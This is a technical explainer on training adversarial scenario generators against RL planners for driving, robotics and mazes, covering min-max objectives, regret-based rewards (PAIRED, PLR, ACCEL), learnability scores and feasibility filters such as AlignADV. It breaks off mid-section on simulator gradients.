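# Training a scenario generator against a planner: the min-max game, critic surrogates and instability

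## The generator, the planner and the game between them

Adversarial scenario training prepares one neural network, the planner, for rare and difficult situations by having another, the generator, produce them. The planner acts inside a simulator, where it drives a car, walks a robot or finds a way through a maze. The generator sets the conditions the planner faces, such as the path of another car, the mass of the robot or the layout of the maze. A complete set of these conditions is called a scenario. The planner learns to score highly in the scenarios that the generator currently proposes, while the generator learns to propose scenarios in which the current planner scores badly.

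Training a scenario generator against a planner is a way to produce hard cases, which are otherwise scarce. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Attacks to Curricula* that traffic accidents are too rare for ordinary driving data alone to train or test a driving system properly. Scenarios written by hand depend on what experts think of, and replayed recordings mostly show uneventful traffic. Ding (2023) describes the adversarial alternative as "essentially a game between two components" in *Critical Scenario Generation for Developing Trustworthy Autonomy*. In one of Ding's examples, a generator makes the terrain steeper as a four-legged robot learns to keep its footing.

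Names vary from paper to paper. The planner also goes by student, protagonist, defender, ego policy or agent, and the generator by teacher, adversary or attacker. The objective varies much less. Write θ for the planner's parameters (the weights of its network), ψ for the generator's, and J(θ, ψ) for the score that the planner collects on average in the generator's scenarios. Then the problem is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\psi}\; J(\theta,\psi).$$

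The objective is read from the inside out. For any given planner, the inner minimum finds the generator that gives it the lowest score. The outer maximum then selects the planner whose worst-case score is highest. Mei and colleagues write this objective for driving, where the generator takes a recorded traffic scene and rewrites the future path of a nearby car. *SPHINX* (2026), another driving paper, states the adversarial problem with a loss instead of a score, so its generator maximises and its planner minimises. The two versions differ only in sign, but they are easy to confuse.

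The minimum ranges only over what the designer lets the generator do. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which introduces the driving system ADV-0, limits ψ to physically plausible settings. This limit matters because an unrestricted generator can make every scenario hopeless for the planner.

### Returns, gradients and critics

The planner works in steps. At step t it observes a state s_t, takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t. In driving, the reward typically encourages progress along the route and heavily penalises collisions. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted:

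$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. In an example from Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the planner reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so discounting favours speed. A γ close to 1 makes the planner give more weight to distant rewards, but the computation needed by most solution algorithms grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) (Grand-Clément, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). J is the return averaged over the randomness in both the simulator and the planner's choices.

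A policy is the rule that turns what the planner observes into probabilities over actions. Policy-gradient methods improve it by trial. They run the simulator, record which actions the policy took and what return followed each, and then shift θ so that actions with high returns become more probable. In its simplest form the estimate is

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \text{average over runs of } \sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

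where π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took, and G_t is the return from step t onwards. No derivative of the simulator appears in the formula. The simulator only has to run.

G_t is noisy because it comes from a single run, and another run might have gone quite differently. Actor-critic methods, as *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) explains, replace that one sample with the expected return over all the runs that could follow. A second network, the critic, learns to predict this expected return from the state and the action. In scenario training, the critic can also take the scenario as an input, and its slope with respect to the scenario can then serve as a training signal for the generator.

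The remaining vocabulary comes from game theory. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, which is why a single function J can describe both sides here. A best response is the strategy that does best against an opponent who stays put. A saddle point is a pair (θ*, ψ*) in which each side is a best response to the other:

$$J(\theta,\psi^*) \;\le\; J(\theta^*,\psi^*) \;\le\; J(\theta^*,\psi) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } \psi.$$

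At a saddle point, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, this is the same as a Nash equilibrium. The name comes from the shape of the payoff surface, which, like the middle of a saddle, is at a maximum along the planner's direction and a minimum along the generator's.

### When the generator moves

In many systems the generator fixes the scenario before the episode starts. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, study mazes in which the generator places the obstacles and the goal before the planner starts moving. Their method rewards the generator for regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the planner's return, rather than for the planner's failure alone. Procedurally generated video-game levels have the same structure. The generator makes one move per episode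 and receives one payoff. A scenario may still contain events that unfold over time, such as a schedule of pushes on a robot, but the generator writes the schedule in advance and cannot react to what the planner does.

An adversary that acts step by step can react as the scenario unfolds. In *ScenePilot* (2026), a learned scenario policy observes the state of the road at each time step and chooses a joint action for every road user except the tested car. The tested car follows a fixed driving policy, so it is part of the adversary's environment.

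The theory of robust Markov decision processes gives a fairly precise account of how much this difference matters. In these decision problems, an opponent called nature picks the transition probabilities from a permitted set. A 2024 survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues, also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treats them as a game between the agent and nature. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reproduces Iyengar's 2005 definitions, in which a static adversary must make the same choice every time the same state and action come up, while a dynamic adversary may choose again each time. The dynamic adversary can always make the same choices as the static one, so the planner's value against it is never higher than against the static one.

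*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives a small example in which the value is strictly lower when nature can respond to the path taken to a state. A policy reaches state M by a left or a right branch, each with probability one half. From M, it moves to X with probability p, which nature chooses, and to Y otherwise. After the left branch, the policy receives half a point at X and nothing at Y. The right branch gives half a point before M, and the policy then receives another half point at Y and nothing at X. If nature must use the same p for both branches, the effects cancel and the expected total is half a point for any p. If nature can choose p separately for each branch, it makes X unlikely after the left one and Y unlikely after the right one. With p confined between 0.2 and 0.8, the expected total then drops to 0.35.

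The gap arises because this policy's behavior in M depends on how it got there. Iyengar proved that the static and dynamic worst cases are the same for a policy that depends only on the current state. But the result assumes that nature can choose separately for each state and action, and scenario generators often break that assumption. A robot, for example, has the same mass in every state. An adversary that could change the mass from step to step might be much harsher than one that sets it once.

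Suilen and colleagues show that the value of a step-by-step game can also depend on the order of moves within each step, because it can matter whether nature, the adversary, sees the agent's latest action before moving. An adversary that sees the action has an advantage that a real disturbance, such as a patch of ice, would not have.

### Who commits first

One player may commit to its whole strategy before the other responds, whether the generator fixes scenarios in advance or acts at every step of an episode. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, and they call the player who commits first the leader and the other the follower.

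Here the order of the max and the min starts to matter. In max over θ of min over ψ, the planner commits and the generator answers with its best response. Swap the two operators and the generator commits while the planner answers. Replying is never a disadvantage, so

$$\max_\theta \min_\psi J(\theta,\psi) \;\le\; \min_\psi \max_\theta J(\theta,\psi),$$

and the gap can be large. Take J = sin(θ + ψ), with both players free to choose any number. If the planner commits first, the generator can always pick a ψ that brings J down to −1. If the generator commits first, the planner can always bring it up to +1. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) use this function in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* to show that a perfectly smooth game may have no saddle point in fixed, non-random strategies.

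The two sides are equal under certain conditions. In one standard case, J is concave in the planner's variables and convex in the generator's, and both players choose from well-behaved sets. In another, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, each player has finitely many options and may randomise over them. When the players are neural networks, J is not generally concave in the planner's weights and convex in the generator's. Von Neumann's theorem would require a probability distribution over many settings of the weights, but an ordinary training run searches for only one.

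Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, argue that the planner should move first, as the leader, because engineers finish training it before it is tested in the world. That seems correct for any planner that will be used outside the simulator. The min-max value assumes that the planner chooses its policy after seeing the generator's choice, which a deployed planner can't do. Huang and colleagues also adapt the classical result that if the generator has exactly one best response to every planner, the leader's return is at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium. In a strictly zero-sum game with a saddle point the two returns are equal, so the planner can gain from leading only when the payoffs are not exact opposites.

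### The alternating procedure

The usual way of training the pair goes back to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a method known as RARL. The method addresses the problem that robots trained in simulation fail when friction or mass differs from the simulator's. It draws on H-infinity control, a branch of control theory in which engineers treat errors in their model of a machine as extra forces on it. Morimoto and Doya had already applied this idea to reinforcement learning in 2005. RARL trains a second network, the adversary, to apply the forces. On the half-cheetah, a two-dimensional simulated runner with two legs, the adversary pushes on the torso and both feet at every time step. Its reward is the negative of the planner's.

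Training starts both networks from random weights and then repeats two phases:

1. Freeze the adversary. Run the simulator with the current pair, update the planner from the recorded rewards, and repeat this for a set number of updates.
2. Freeze the planner. Collect fresh runs, update the adversary from the negated rewards, and again repeat for a set number of updates.

Freezing one player while the other trains makes the frozen player part of the environment, so each phase is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem that a standard policy-gradient algorithm can handle. Training against a permanently frozen adversary would not be enough, because the planner could overfit to its particular pushes. Neither phase has to reach a full best response before the next begins, and the procedure does not guarantee that the pair converges instead of cycling.

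Pinto and colleagues write the max-min and min-max values of their game as equal, citing results for two-player Markov games. Huang and colleagues reply that this equality does not hold in general when the policies are neural networks, for the reason given above.

The experiments covered five simulated bodies, with 50 training runs from different random starts on each. Tested with no adversary present, RARL's planners had a higher average return than planners trained by the same algorithm without an adversary on four of the five. The fifth, an inverted pendulum, was easy for both. RARL's best single planner was ahead on the two-legged walker (5854 against 5418) and the half-cheetah (5444 against 5093), but slightly behind on the hopper and the swimmer. RARL's planners also held up better when the testers changed mass and friction. With the adversary's maximum force set to zero, the method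 reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. Very large forces make learning unstable, and a strong enough adversary can prevent the planner from ever completing the task.

ADV-0 keeps the same alternation in 2026, with an inner loop for the attacker and an outer loop for the driving policy.

The scheme closely resembles generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN's generator turns random noise into a sample, such as an image, and its opponent, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a sample came from real data. Both networks train on a single value function, which the discriminator raises and the generator lowers. Training alternates between one or more discriminator steps (one in the original experiments) and a single generator step.

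The difference is in how the generator learns to improve. A GAN's image goes straight into the discriminator, which is differentiable, so backpropagation can compute how the discriminator's output would change with each pixel and, in turn, with each of the generator's weights. In scenario training, a simulator usually stands between the two networks. It takes in the scenario, runs the planner for many steps and produces a return. Most physics simulators don't provide derivatives, and gradients are hard to carry through long runs anyway, as *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* notes. So even full knowledge of the planner's weights isn't enough to work out whether the generator should move the other car half a metre forward or back.

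### A running example

A game small enough to solve by hand has the same structure. The planner picks a driving speed of 5, 10 or 20 m/s before seeing where another car cuts in. The generator picks whether that car appears 2, 8, 20 or 50 m ahead. For simplicity, the other car is a stationary obstacle.

The planner reacts after 0.5 s and then brakes at 8 m/s². At speed v it covers 0.5v metres before braking and v²/16 metres while braking, so it needs about 4.1 m to stop from 5 m/s, 11.3 m from 10 m/s and 35 m from 20 m/s. If it stops in time, its return is its speed divided by 20, which rewards faster driving. If it crashes, its return is −1. The generator receives the negative of whatever the planner gets. The planner's returns are:

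| Planner's speed | Cut-in at 2 m | Cut-in at 8 m | Cut-in at 20 m | Cut-in at 50 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m/s | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 m/s | −1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 m/s | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

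## Choosing what the generator is rewarded for

If the generator in the driving game receives the negative of the planner's return, a cut-in at 2 m is optimal for it. The planner then scores −1 whatever speed it chooses, so it learns nothing. Dennis and colleagues observed the same problem in mazes, where a generator with this reward walls off the goal. They also observed it on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where they let the adversary's torques grow from a tenth of the planner's own strength to the full amount over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, the adversary drove the planner's return to zero, where it stayed.

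Many driving systems aim for collisions instead of low returns. Mei and colleagues write the probability of a collision as a product:

$$P(\text{other car's path}) \times P(\text{planner's path} \mid \text{other car's path}) \times P(\text{collision} \mid \text{both paths}).$$

The probability of the other car's path comes from a model of ordinary traffic, so a manoeuvre that few drivers would attempt earns little reward even if it guarantees a crash. This keeps scenarios closer to real roads. But an unavoidable crash can still score highly if the other driver's behaviour is ordinary enough, and nothing short of a crash earns any reward. An overcautious planner that drives at 5 m/s earns 0.25 from a cut-in at 50 m, when it could have earned 1 at 20 m/s. A collision reward gives the generator no reason to propose that scenario, so the overcaution goes uncorrected. Negative return has the same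 problem, because the planner earns even less from a cut-in at 2 m.

### Regret

Dennis and colleagues reward the generator for regret instead. With J(θ, ω) for the planner's average return in scenario ω,

$$\text{regret}(\theta,\omega) = \max_{\theta'} J(\theta',\omega) - J(\theta,\omega).$$

At 2 m the best possible return is itself −1, so the regret of every speed is zero and the generator gains nothing by proposing it. The other distances give:

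| Planner's speed | Cut-in at 8 m | Cut-in at 20 m | Cut-in at 50 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m/s | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 m/s | 1.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 20 m/s | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0 |

The generator now proposes 20 m against a planner at 20 m/s, 8 m against one at 10 m/s, and 50 m against one at 5 m/s. At 50 m, the 5 m/s planner's only fault is driving too slowly. Worst-case return could not separate the three speeds, since all of them score −1 at 2 m. Worst-case regret does differ between them, and is lowest for 5 m/s, at 0.75.

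That choice illustrates a theorem of Dennis and colleagues. Suppose that every outcome is a success or a failure, that the gap between the two classes exceeds the spread within either, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Minimising the worst regret then selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. In the driving game, crashes score −1 and successes between 0.25 and 1, so the gap is 1.25 and the spread 0.75. At 5 m/s, the planner avoids a crash in every cut-in where any speed would avoid one. But the conclusion depends on the planner committing to one speed. A planner that randomises its speed can lower its worst average regret to about 0.52, but only by sometimes driving too fast for the 8 m cut-in.

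### PAIRED: a second planner as the yardstick

The best possible return is easy to read off a table of twelve numbers. In a maze or a traffic scene nobody knows it, so every practical method has to estimate regret. Dennis and colleagues do so by training a second planner, the antagonist, alongside the one they want to keep, the protagonist. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), repeats four steps:

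1. The generator builds a scenario, in the mazes one object at a time.
2. Both planners run several episodes in it.
3. The antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return becomes the regret estimate.
4. A reinforcement-learning update trains the generator and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

Neither planner can solve an impossible maze, so the generator gets no reward for building one. If the planners are also rewarded for finishing quickly, the generator does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't, because the antagonist's return is highest there. As the protagonist masters the easy mazes, the generator has to build harder ones.

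Dennis and colleagues tested the planners on human-designed mazes, with five training runs per method and ten trials each. Planners trained with PAIRED solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Planners trained against a negative-return generator solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and planners trained on random layouts solved neither.

The estimate is only as good as the antagonist. If both planners drive at 20 m/s, PAIRED's estimate for the 20 m cut-in is zero, although the true regret is 1.5. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its worst regret at a Nash equilibrium, provided that the generator and antagonist together form a best response to it. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, point out that training may never get there. If the antagonist stops improving, the protagonist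 only has to match it. In their version, which trains software to fill in forms and book flights on generated websites, neither planner has a fixed role:

$$\text{regret estimate} = \max(R_A, R_P) - \tfrac{1}{2}(R_A + R_P).$$

Here R_A and R_P are the returns of the two planners, so the estimate is half the gap between them, whichever is higher. The weaker planner always has a stronger one to catch up with, but the estimate is still zero when both planners have the same weakness. Gur and colleagues also add a budget, which penalises the generator for building complicated websites that the planners can't complete. Scenarios from learned generators of this kind also tend to lose variety.

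### Estimating regret with one planner

Other methods drop the antagonist and use the planner's own critic, which predicts the return from a given state (written V). Many also have no trained generator. Prioritised level replay (PLR) draws scenarios at random, scores them and keeps the highest scorers for repeated training. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the scenarios it has kept. The score takes the place of the generator's reward.

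A common score, positive value loss, averages the planner's pleasant surprises over an episode of T steps:

$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Big), \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The term δ_t is the amount by which one step went better than the critic predicted, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later surprises count. The reasoning is that a planner that sometimes beats its own average could probably do so more often. Its alternative, Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), replaces the surprise with the gap between the highest return the planner has ever achieved in the scenario, R_max, and the critic's prediction:

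$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big).$$

Positive value loss depends on the current policy, which may be far from the best one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) says MaxMC removes part of this bias, but R_max is only the best return the planner has achieved so far. If the planner has always crashed at an 8 m cut-in and its critic has learned to expect the crash, MaxMC is zero there, although the true regret is 1.25.

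Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested how these scores behave in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot navigates to a goal using laser range readings. They collected 2,500 scenarios, spread evenly across planner success rates from 0% to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with success rate. Positive value loss varied so much that scenarios the planner had already mastered often ranked alongside useful ones. They suggest that the critic is probably the cause, because it can't predict returns well when the robot sees so little of its surroundings. True regret worked well where they could compute it, so the problem was in the estimates.

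### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues therefore score scenarios by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of attempts in which the planner succeeds. One can read the product as the chance of a success to learn from, p, times the room for improvement, 1 − p. It is also the variance of a success-or-failure outcome. It peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero for scenarios that the planner always or never solves.

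The four rewards rank the cut-ins differently. For a beginner that picks each of the three speeds a third of the time, and with success meaning no crash, they come to:

| Generator's reward | 2 m | 8 m | 20 m | 50 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision probability | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Negative return | 1 | 0.58 | 0.08 | −0.58 |
| Regret | 0 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |

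Learnability gives no reward for the impossible cut-in, and computing it doesn't require knowing the best return. But it ignores how much is at stake, so the 8 m and 20 m scenarios earn the same reward. The 50 m scenario earns none because the planner never crashes there, though it often drives too slowly. Learnability also falls to zero once the planner settles on one speed, because each scenario then either always or never ends in a crash.

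Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability, has no trained generator either. By default it tries the planner in 5,000 random scenarios, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and then trains the planner for 50 rounds on an equal mix of these and new random scenarios. It beat random scenarios, PLR and ACCEL in all four test domains. Estimating p takes many extra episodes, which finish quickly in simulators that run thousands of copies on one graphics processor. In a slow traffic simulator, this might take longer than the training itself.

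### Newer estimators

In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) added a key and a locked door to the mazes and found that Sampling for Learnability did badly at training planners for mazes that require the key. In most random mazes, the planner can walk around the door instead. The method may have done badly because it uses only the final outcome of each episode.

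Their own score, Maximised Negative Advantage, looks for opportunities that the planner reached and then wasted. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.3 at the start, the planner reaches a position from which it predicts 0.8, and the episode ends in failure. If the prediction is right, a better planner could have had at least 0.8, so the regret is at least 0.5. In general, ignoring randomness in the environment and errors in the critic,

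$$\text{regret} \;\ge\; \max_{n}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^n V(s_n)\Big) - V(s_0).$$

The final score averages such gaps over different starting points and horizons. An overoptimistic critic could give an impossible maze a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any maze that the planner has never solved. This protects training from impossible mazes but also discards solvable ones that the planner cannot yet solve.

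PLR and ACCEL both improved with this score, and in the key mazes PLR went from performing very poorly to being the best replay method. Mead and colleagues also used the score to reward a trained generator, DEGen, which builds each part of the maze only when the planner is about to see it, so the generator can receive rewards throughout the episode instead of one at the end. DEGen took a clear lead when they enlarged the training mazes from 13 × 13 cells to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21, but training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL.

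In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) keep positive value loss and add the error of a network that predicts the next state. They argue that a planner's shortfall also depends on how well it can foresee the consequences of its actions. They give extra priority to a scenario if the estimated regret of other scenarios fell after the planner trained on it. After 10,000 updates each in mazes, TRACED's planners solved 22% more test mazes, in relative terms, than ACCEL's, using about 6% more computing time. A weakness of the added error term is that a scenario with truly random events will stay hard to predict however well the planner handles it.

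*PACE* (2026) scores a scenario by making a trial update of the planner on it and measuring how far the parameters move, rather than by estimating regret. It then discards the update. This method doesn't need an accurate critic, but a large change in the parameters is not always an improvement.

### When regret stops falling

Even when regret is computed exactly, it can reward the generator for scenarios on which the planner can't improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner in a T-shaped maze with a goal at the left or right end of the crossbar. The planner can't see which end holds the goal, and it receives a reward of 1 for choosing correctly and -1 for choosing wrongly. It can do no better than guess, for an average return of 0, while a planner that knew the goal's location would get 1. The regret is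 therefore 1 in both versions of the maze, and no training will reduce it.

If we add ordinary mazes, which the planner could learn to solve for a reward of 0.9, their regret is at most 0.9, even for a planner that can't solve any of them. A generator that maximises regret will therefore keep proposing the two T-mazes, and the planner will rarely or never see a maze from which it could learn. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Rewarding learnability instead doesn't help, because a guessing planner succeeds half the time, which is where p(1 − p) peaks. The driving game also has irreducible regret, since the planner picks its speed before it sees the cut-in.

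The proposed refinement, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, solves the game in stages. The first stage is the usual regret game, which ends with the generator proposing only the T-mazes. The next stage freezes the planner's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those mazes, removes them from the generator's options and starts a new regret game on the rest. This repeats until the generator has proposed every scenario. Beukman and colleagues prove, for finite sets of scenarios, that the planner keeps its original worst-case guarantee and that each stage either lowers the worst regret on the remaining scenarios or leaves it unchanged. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, clearly outperformed ordinary regret-based training where much of the regret was irreducible. It is a proof of concept. Running it until every scenario has been proposed is infeasible in any large space, and the planner must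 be able to tell from its observations whether it is in a situation with frozen behaviour.

### Regret and the wrong goal

A planner can also learn to pursue the wrong goal competently, which is called goal misgeneralisation. If a mouse always finds cheese in the top left corner of its training mazes, it may learn to go to the corner and ignore cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a regret-maximising generator should expose this failure, because a mouse that runs past the cheese has high regret.

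Their theory concerns the share α of training scenarios in which the two goals call for different behaviour. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a planner counts as well trained if its average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, a planner can meet this standard while pursuing the wrong goal in every scenario. A planner whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible can't pursue the wrong goal everywhere, because a generator free to choose scenarios would pick those in which the goals conflict. Such a planner stays within ε of the best return on any mix of scenarios from the same space, provided that it can observe the whole scenario.

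The experiments used three grid worlds: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests, where the wrong goal is to hoard keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α from 0.001% to 10% and tested the planners only on revealing scenarios. With random sampling, planners in the corner and key worlds pursued the wrong goal until α reached about 10%, while in the dish world 1% was enough to correct them. In the corner world, PLR and ACCEL produced the right behaviour at 1%, because they replayed the revealing mazes far more often than those mazes occurred.

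ACCEL's performance depended heavily on the quality of the regret estimate. With exact regret, computed by solving each maze, it performed well in all three worlds at every positive α tested. With regret estimated from the best return so far, it did worse than random sampling in the key world. The revealing mazes in that world have few chests, so the planner rarely gets a high return by chance and the estimate is too low. Regret has the strongest theoretical case of the four rewards, but these results make it hard to recommend when the best return can't be estimated well.

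### Limits on what the generator may propose

A designer can also keep a simpler reward and restrict the scenarios. In driving, the mildest restriction is to keep scenarios close to real traffic, as the path probability above does. This rules out absurd manoeuvres, but Mei and colleagues note that another car can behave plausibly and still leave the planner with no safe action.

*ScenePilot* tests for physical feasibility. At every time step it computes a score from the distance between the cars, their speeds, and how hard they can brake and steer. A negative score means that no combination of braking and steering could prevent a collision. A separate network learns to predict the risk that the tested car will crash. The generator then solves

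$$\max_{\psi} J_{\text{risk}}(\psi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{feasible}}(\psi) \ge \varepsilon,$$

and training varies ε to cover situations at different distances from the physical limit. Whenever the scenario is at or one step away from a violation, the update ignores risk and improves feasibility only. The target is what *ScenePilot* terms the boundary band, where a crash is avoidable in principle but the tested car crashes anyway.

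Both signals helped the generator cause collisions. In scenarios where another vehicle runs a red light, it caused a collision in 93% of runs with both signals, 75% with physical feasibility alone and 37% with the risk signal alone. Fine-tuning the driving policy on the generated scenarios then cut its collision rate on held-out routes from 85.4% to 7.2%. Scenarios from ChatScene, a rival generator, cut it to 13.4%. *ScenePilot*'s scenarios helped much more than ChatScene's with lane changes and unprotected left turns, but ChatScene's gave better results with obstacles in the road.

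The physical score assumes that drivers react instantly. At 5 m/s, the car in the driving game would then need only about 1.6 m to stop, so the score would treat the 2 m cut-in as avoidable. With the half-second delay, the car always crashes.

### AlignADV: requiring an escape

Mei and colleagues require that some planner can actually get through. Their system, AlignADV, starts from

$$\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[J(\theta,\omega)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\theta'} J(\theta',\omega) \ge \delta,$$

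where δ is the lowest acceptable return. Nobody can search all planners, so a rule-based expert driver stands in for the maximum. The expert knows the exact future path of every other car. AlignADV counts a scenario as solvable if the expert completes at least 85% of the route without a collision. An explicit solver that searches for an escape could serve the same purpose.

For each recorded traffic scene, the generator samples 32 possible paths for a nearby car, and the expert drives against each. AlignADV pairs a solvable path τ⁺ with an unsolvable one τ⁻ and fine-tunes the generator by direct preference optimisation, a technique first developed for language models. Writing g_ψ(τ) for the probability that the generator gives to a path and g_ref for the generator before fine-tuning, the loss is

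$$-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta\log\frac{g_\psi(\tau^+)}{g_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)} - \beta\log\frac{g_\psi(\tau^-)}{g_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\right).$$

Lowering the loss makes solvable paths more likely relative to unsolvable ones. The constant β controls how far the generator may drift from its starting point. If all 32 paths are unsolvable, AlignADV prefers those on which the expert gets further. The number of unsolvable scenarios fell from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The scenarios stayed dangerous, with the average shortest time to collision going from 0.582 to 0.577 seconds.

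The generator's weights then stay fixed. During training, AlignADV adapts to the planner by choosing the sampled path most likely to cause a collision and by selecting which stored scenarios to practise. To select scenarios, it uses a capability predictor, a network that estimates the planner's chance of success, p̂, without running the simulator. One input is a "behavioural fingerprint", the list of actions the current planner would take in 149 standard situations. The other inputs describe the scenario: 20 states from an earlier run, the actions the planner would now take in them, and the returns predicted by the planner's critics and by those of two trained experts. AlignADV selects each scenario with probability proportional to 1 − p̂ and updates the estimates every 25,000 steps.

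This weighting is greatest where the planner always fails, which is where learnability is zero. It makes sense only because the solvability filter has already removed most of the unsolvable scenarios. The predictor's accuracy was only about 73%, although 88.5% of the tenth of scenarios it scored as most likely to end in failure did so.

Mei and colleagues trained on 382 recorded scenes from Waymo's driving data and tested on 98 others, both as recorded and with adversarial changes:

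| Training method | Crash rate, normal | Crash rate, adversarial | Steps to bring normal crash rate below 16% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% | not reached |
| Unfiltered adversarial scenarios | 15.95% | 35.77% | 950,002 |
| Solvable scenarios, random selection | 14.79% | 33.27% | 692,842 |
| Full AlignADV | 11.80% | 31.37% | 564,274 |

The headline saving of 40.6% of training steps, in the last row, is the most favourable of several figures. The unfiltered method finished its million-step run at 15.95%, so it only just crossed the 16% line, near the end. On the adversarial tests the saving was 30.9%. The step counts also exclude preparation, which includes the expert's runs and the simulations needed to train the predictor. In normal traffic, the improvement from the filter alone is smaller than the variation between training runs. Selection by predicted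 capability added more there, while selection by fixed difficulty or by past results did no better than chance on crash rate.

### What the filters leave out

A filter may remove dangers that the planner will meet on the road. Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* that, when the physics is deterministic, one success proves that a scenario is solvable, but a failure may only mean that the driver was not good enough. AlignADV's expert brakes for threats from the front or side, accelerates away from threats behind, and otherwise follows its lane. Because it doesn't swerve, the filter will tend to reject scenarios in which swerving is the only escape, and the planner will get little practice at it. The expert also has perfect foresight, so the filter may make the opposite error and accept scenarios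 in which the expert escapes from a car that no real sensor could have detected in time.

A different problem with filters that judge each moment separately is that they can reject crashes the planner could have avoided by acting earlier. A car at 20 m/s with an obstacle 8 m ahead can't brake in time, so a test of physical feasibility at that moment may reject the scenario, even though the planner could have survived by approaching at 5 m/s. If the generator avoids such moments, the training data will lack this evidence that the planner was driving too fast. Even a truly unavoidable crash can be worth practising if the return distinguishes a slow impact from a fast one. In the driving game both score −1, so the 2 m cut-in is useless for training partly because of how the designer wrote the reward.

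An unfiltered generator is still a problem. In an example from So and colleagues, an adversary combines an extreme snowstorm with a speed at which any car would lose its grip, and a planner that trains only on this never learns to drive in good weather. Their alternative, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, keeps scenarios in training even when it is unclear whether they can be solved. It trains a classifier to estimate which scenarios are solvable, treating observed successes as reliable evidence and giving less weight to failures. Part of the training then uses scenarios the planner has solved before but now handles badly, and part uses scenarios that no planner has yet solved. On simulated robots, the resulting planners stayed safe across over 50% more of the difficult starting conditions than those of the best earlier method.

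## Passing gradients to the generator through a learned critic

Whichever reward the designer chooses, training the generator requires information about how changes to the scenario would change that reward. A generator that sets the scenario once per episode receives a single number, which doesn't indicate which part of the scenario mattered. For a scenario with 20 parameters, a gradient instead provides 20 numbers, one for the effect of a small change in each parameter. If the generator's reward is the negative of the planner's return, it needs the gradient of J(θ, ω), the planner's average return in scenario ω, with respect to ω.

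### The missing derivative

The direct way to get this gradient is to differentiate the simulator. Let f be the rule that produces the next state, so that s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, ω). A change in the scenario alters each state directly, and also indirectly through the state before it:

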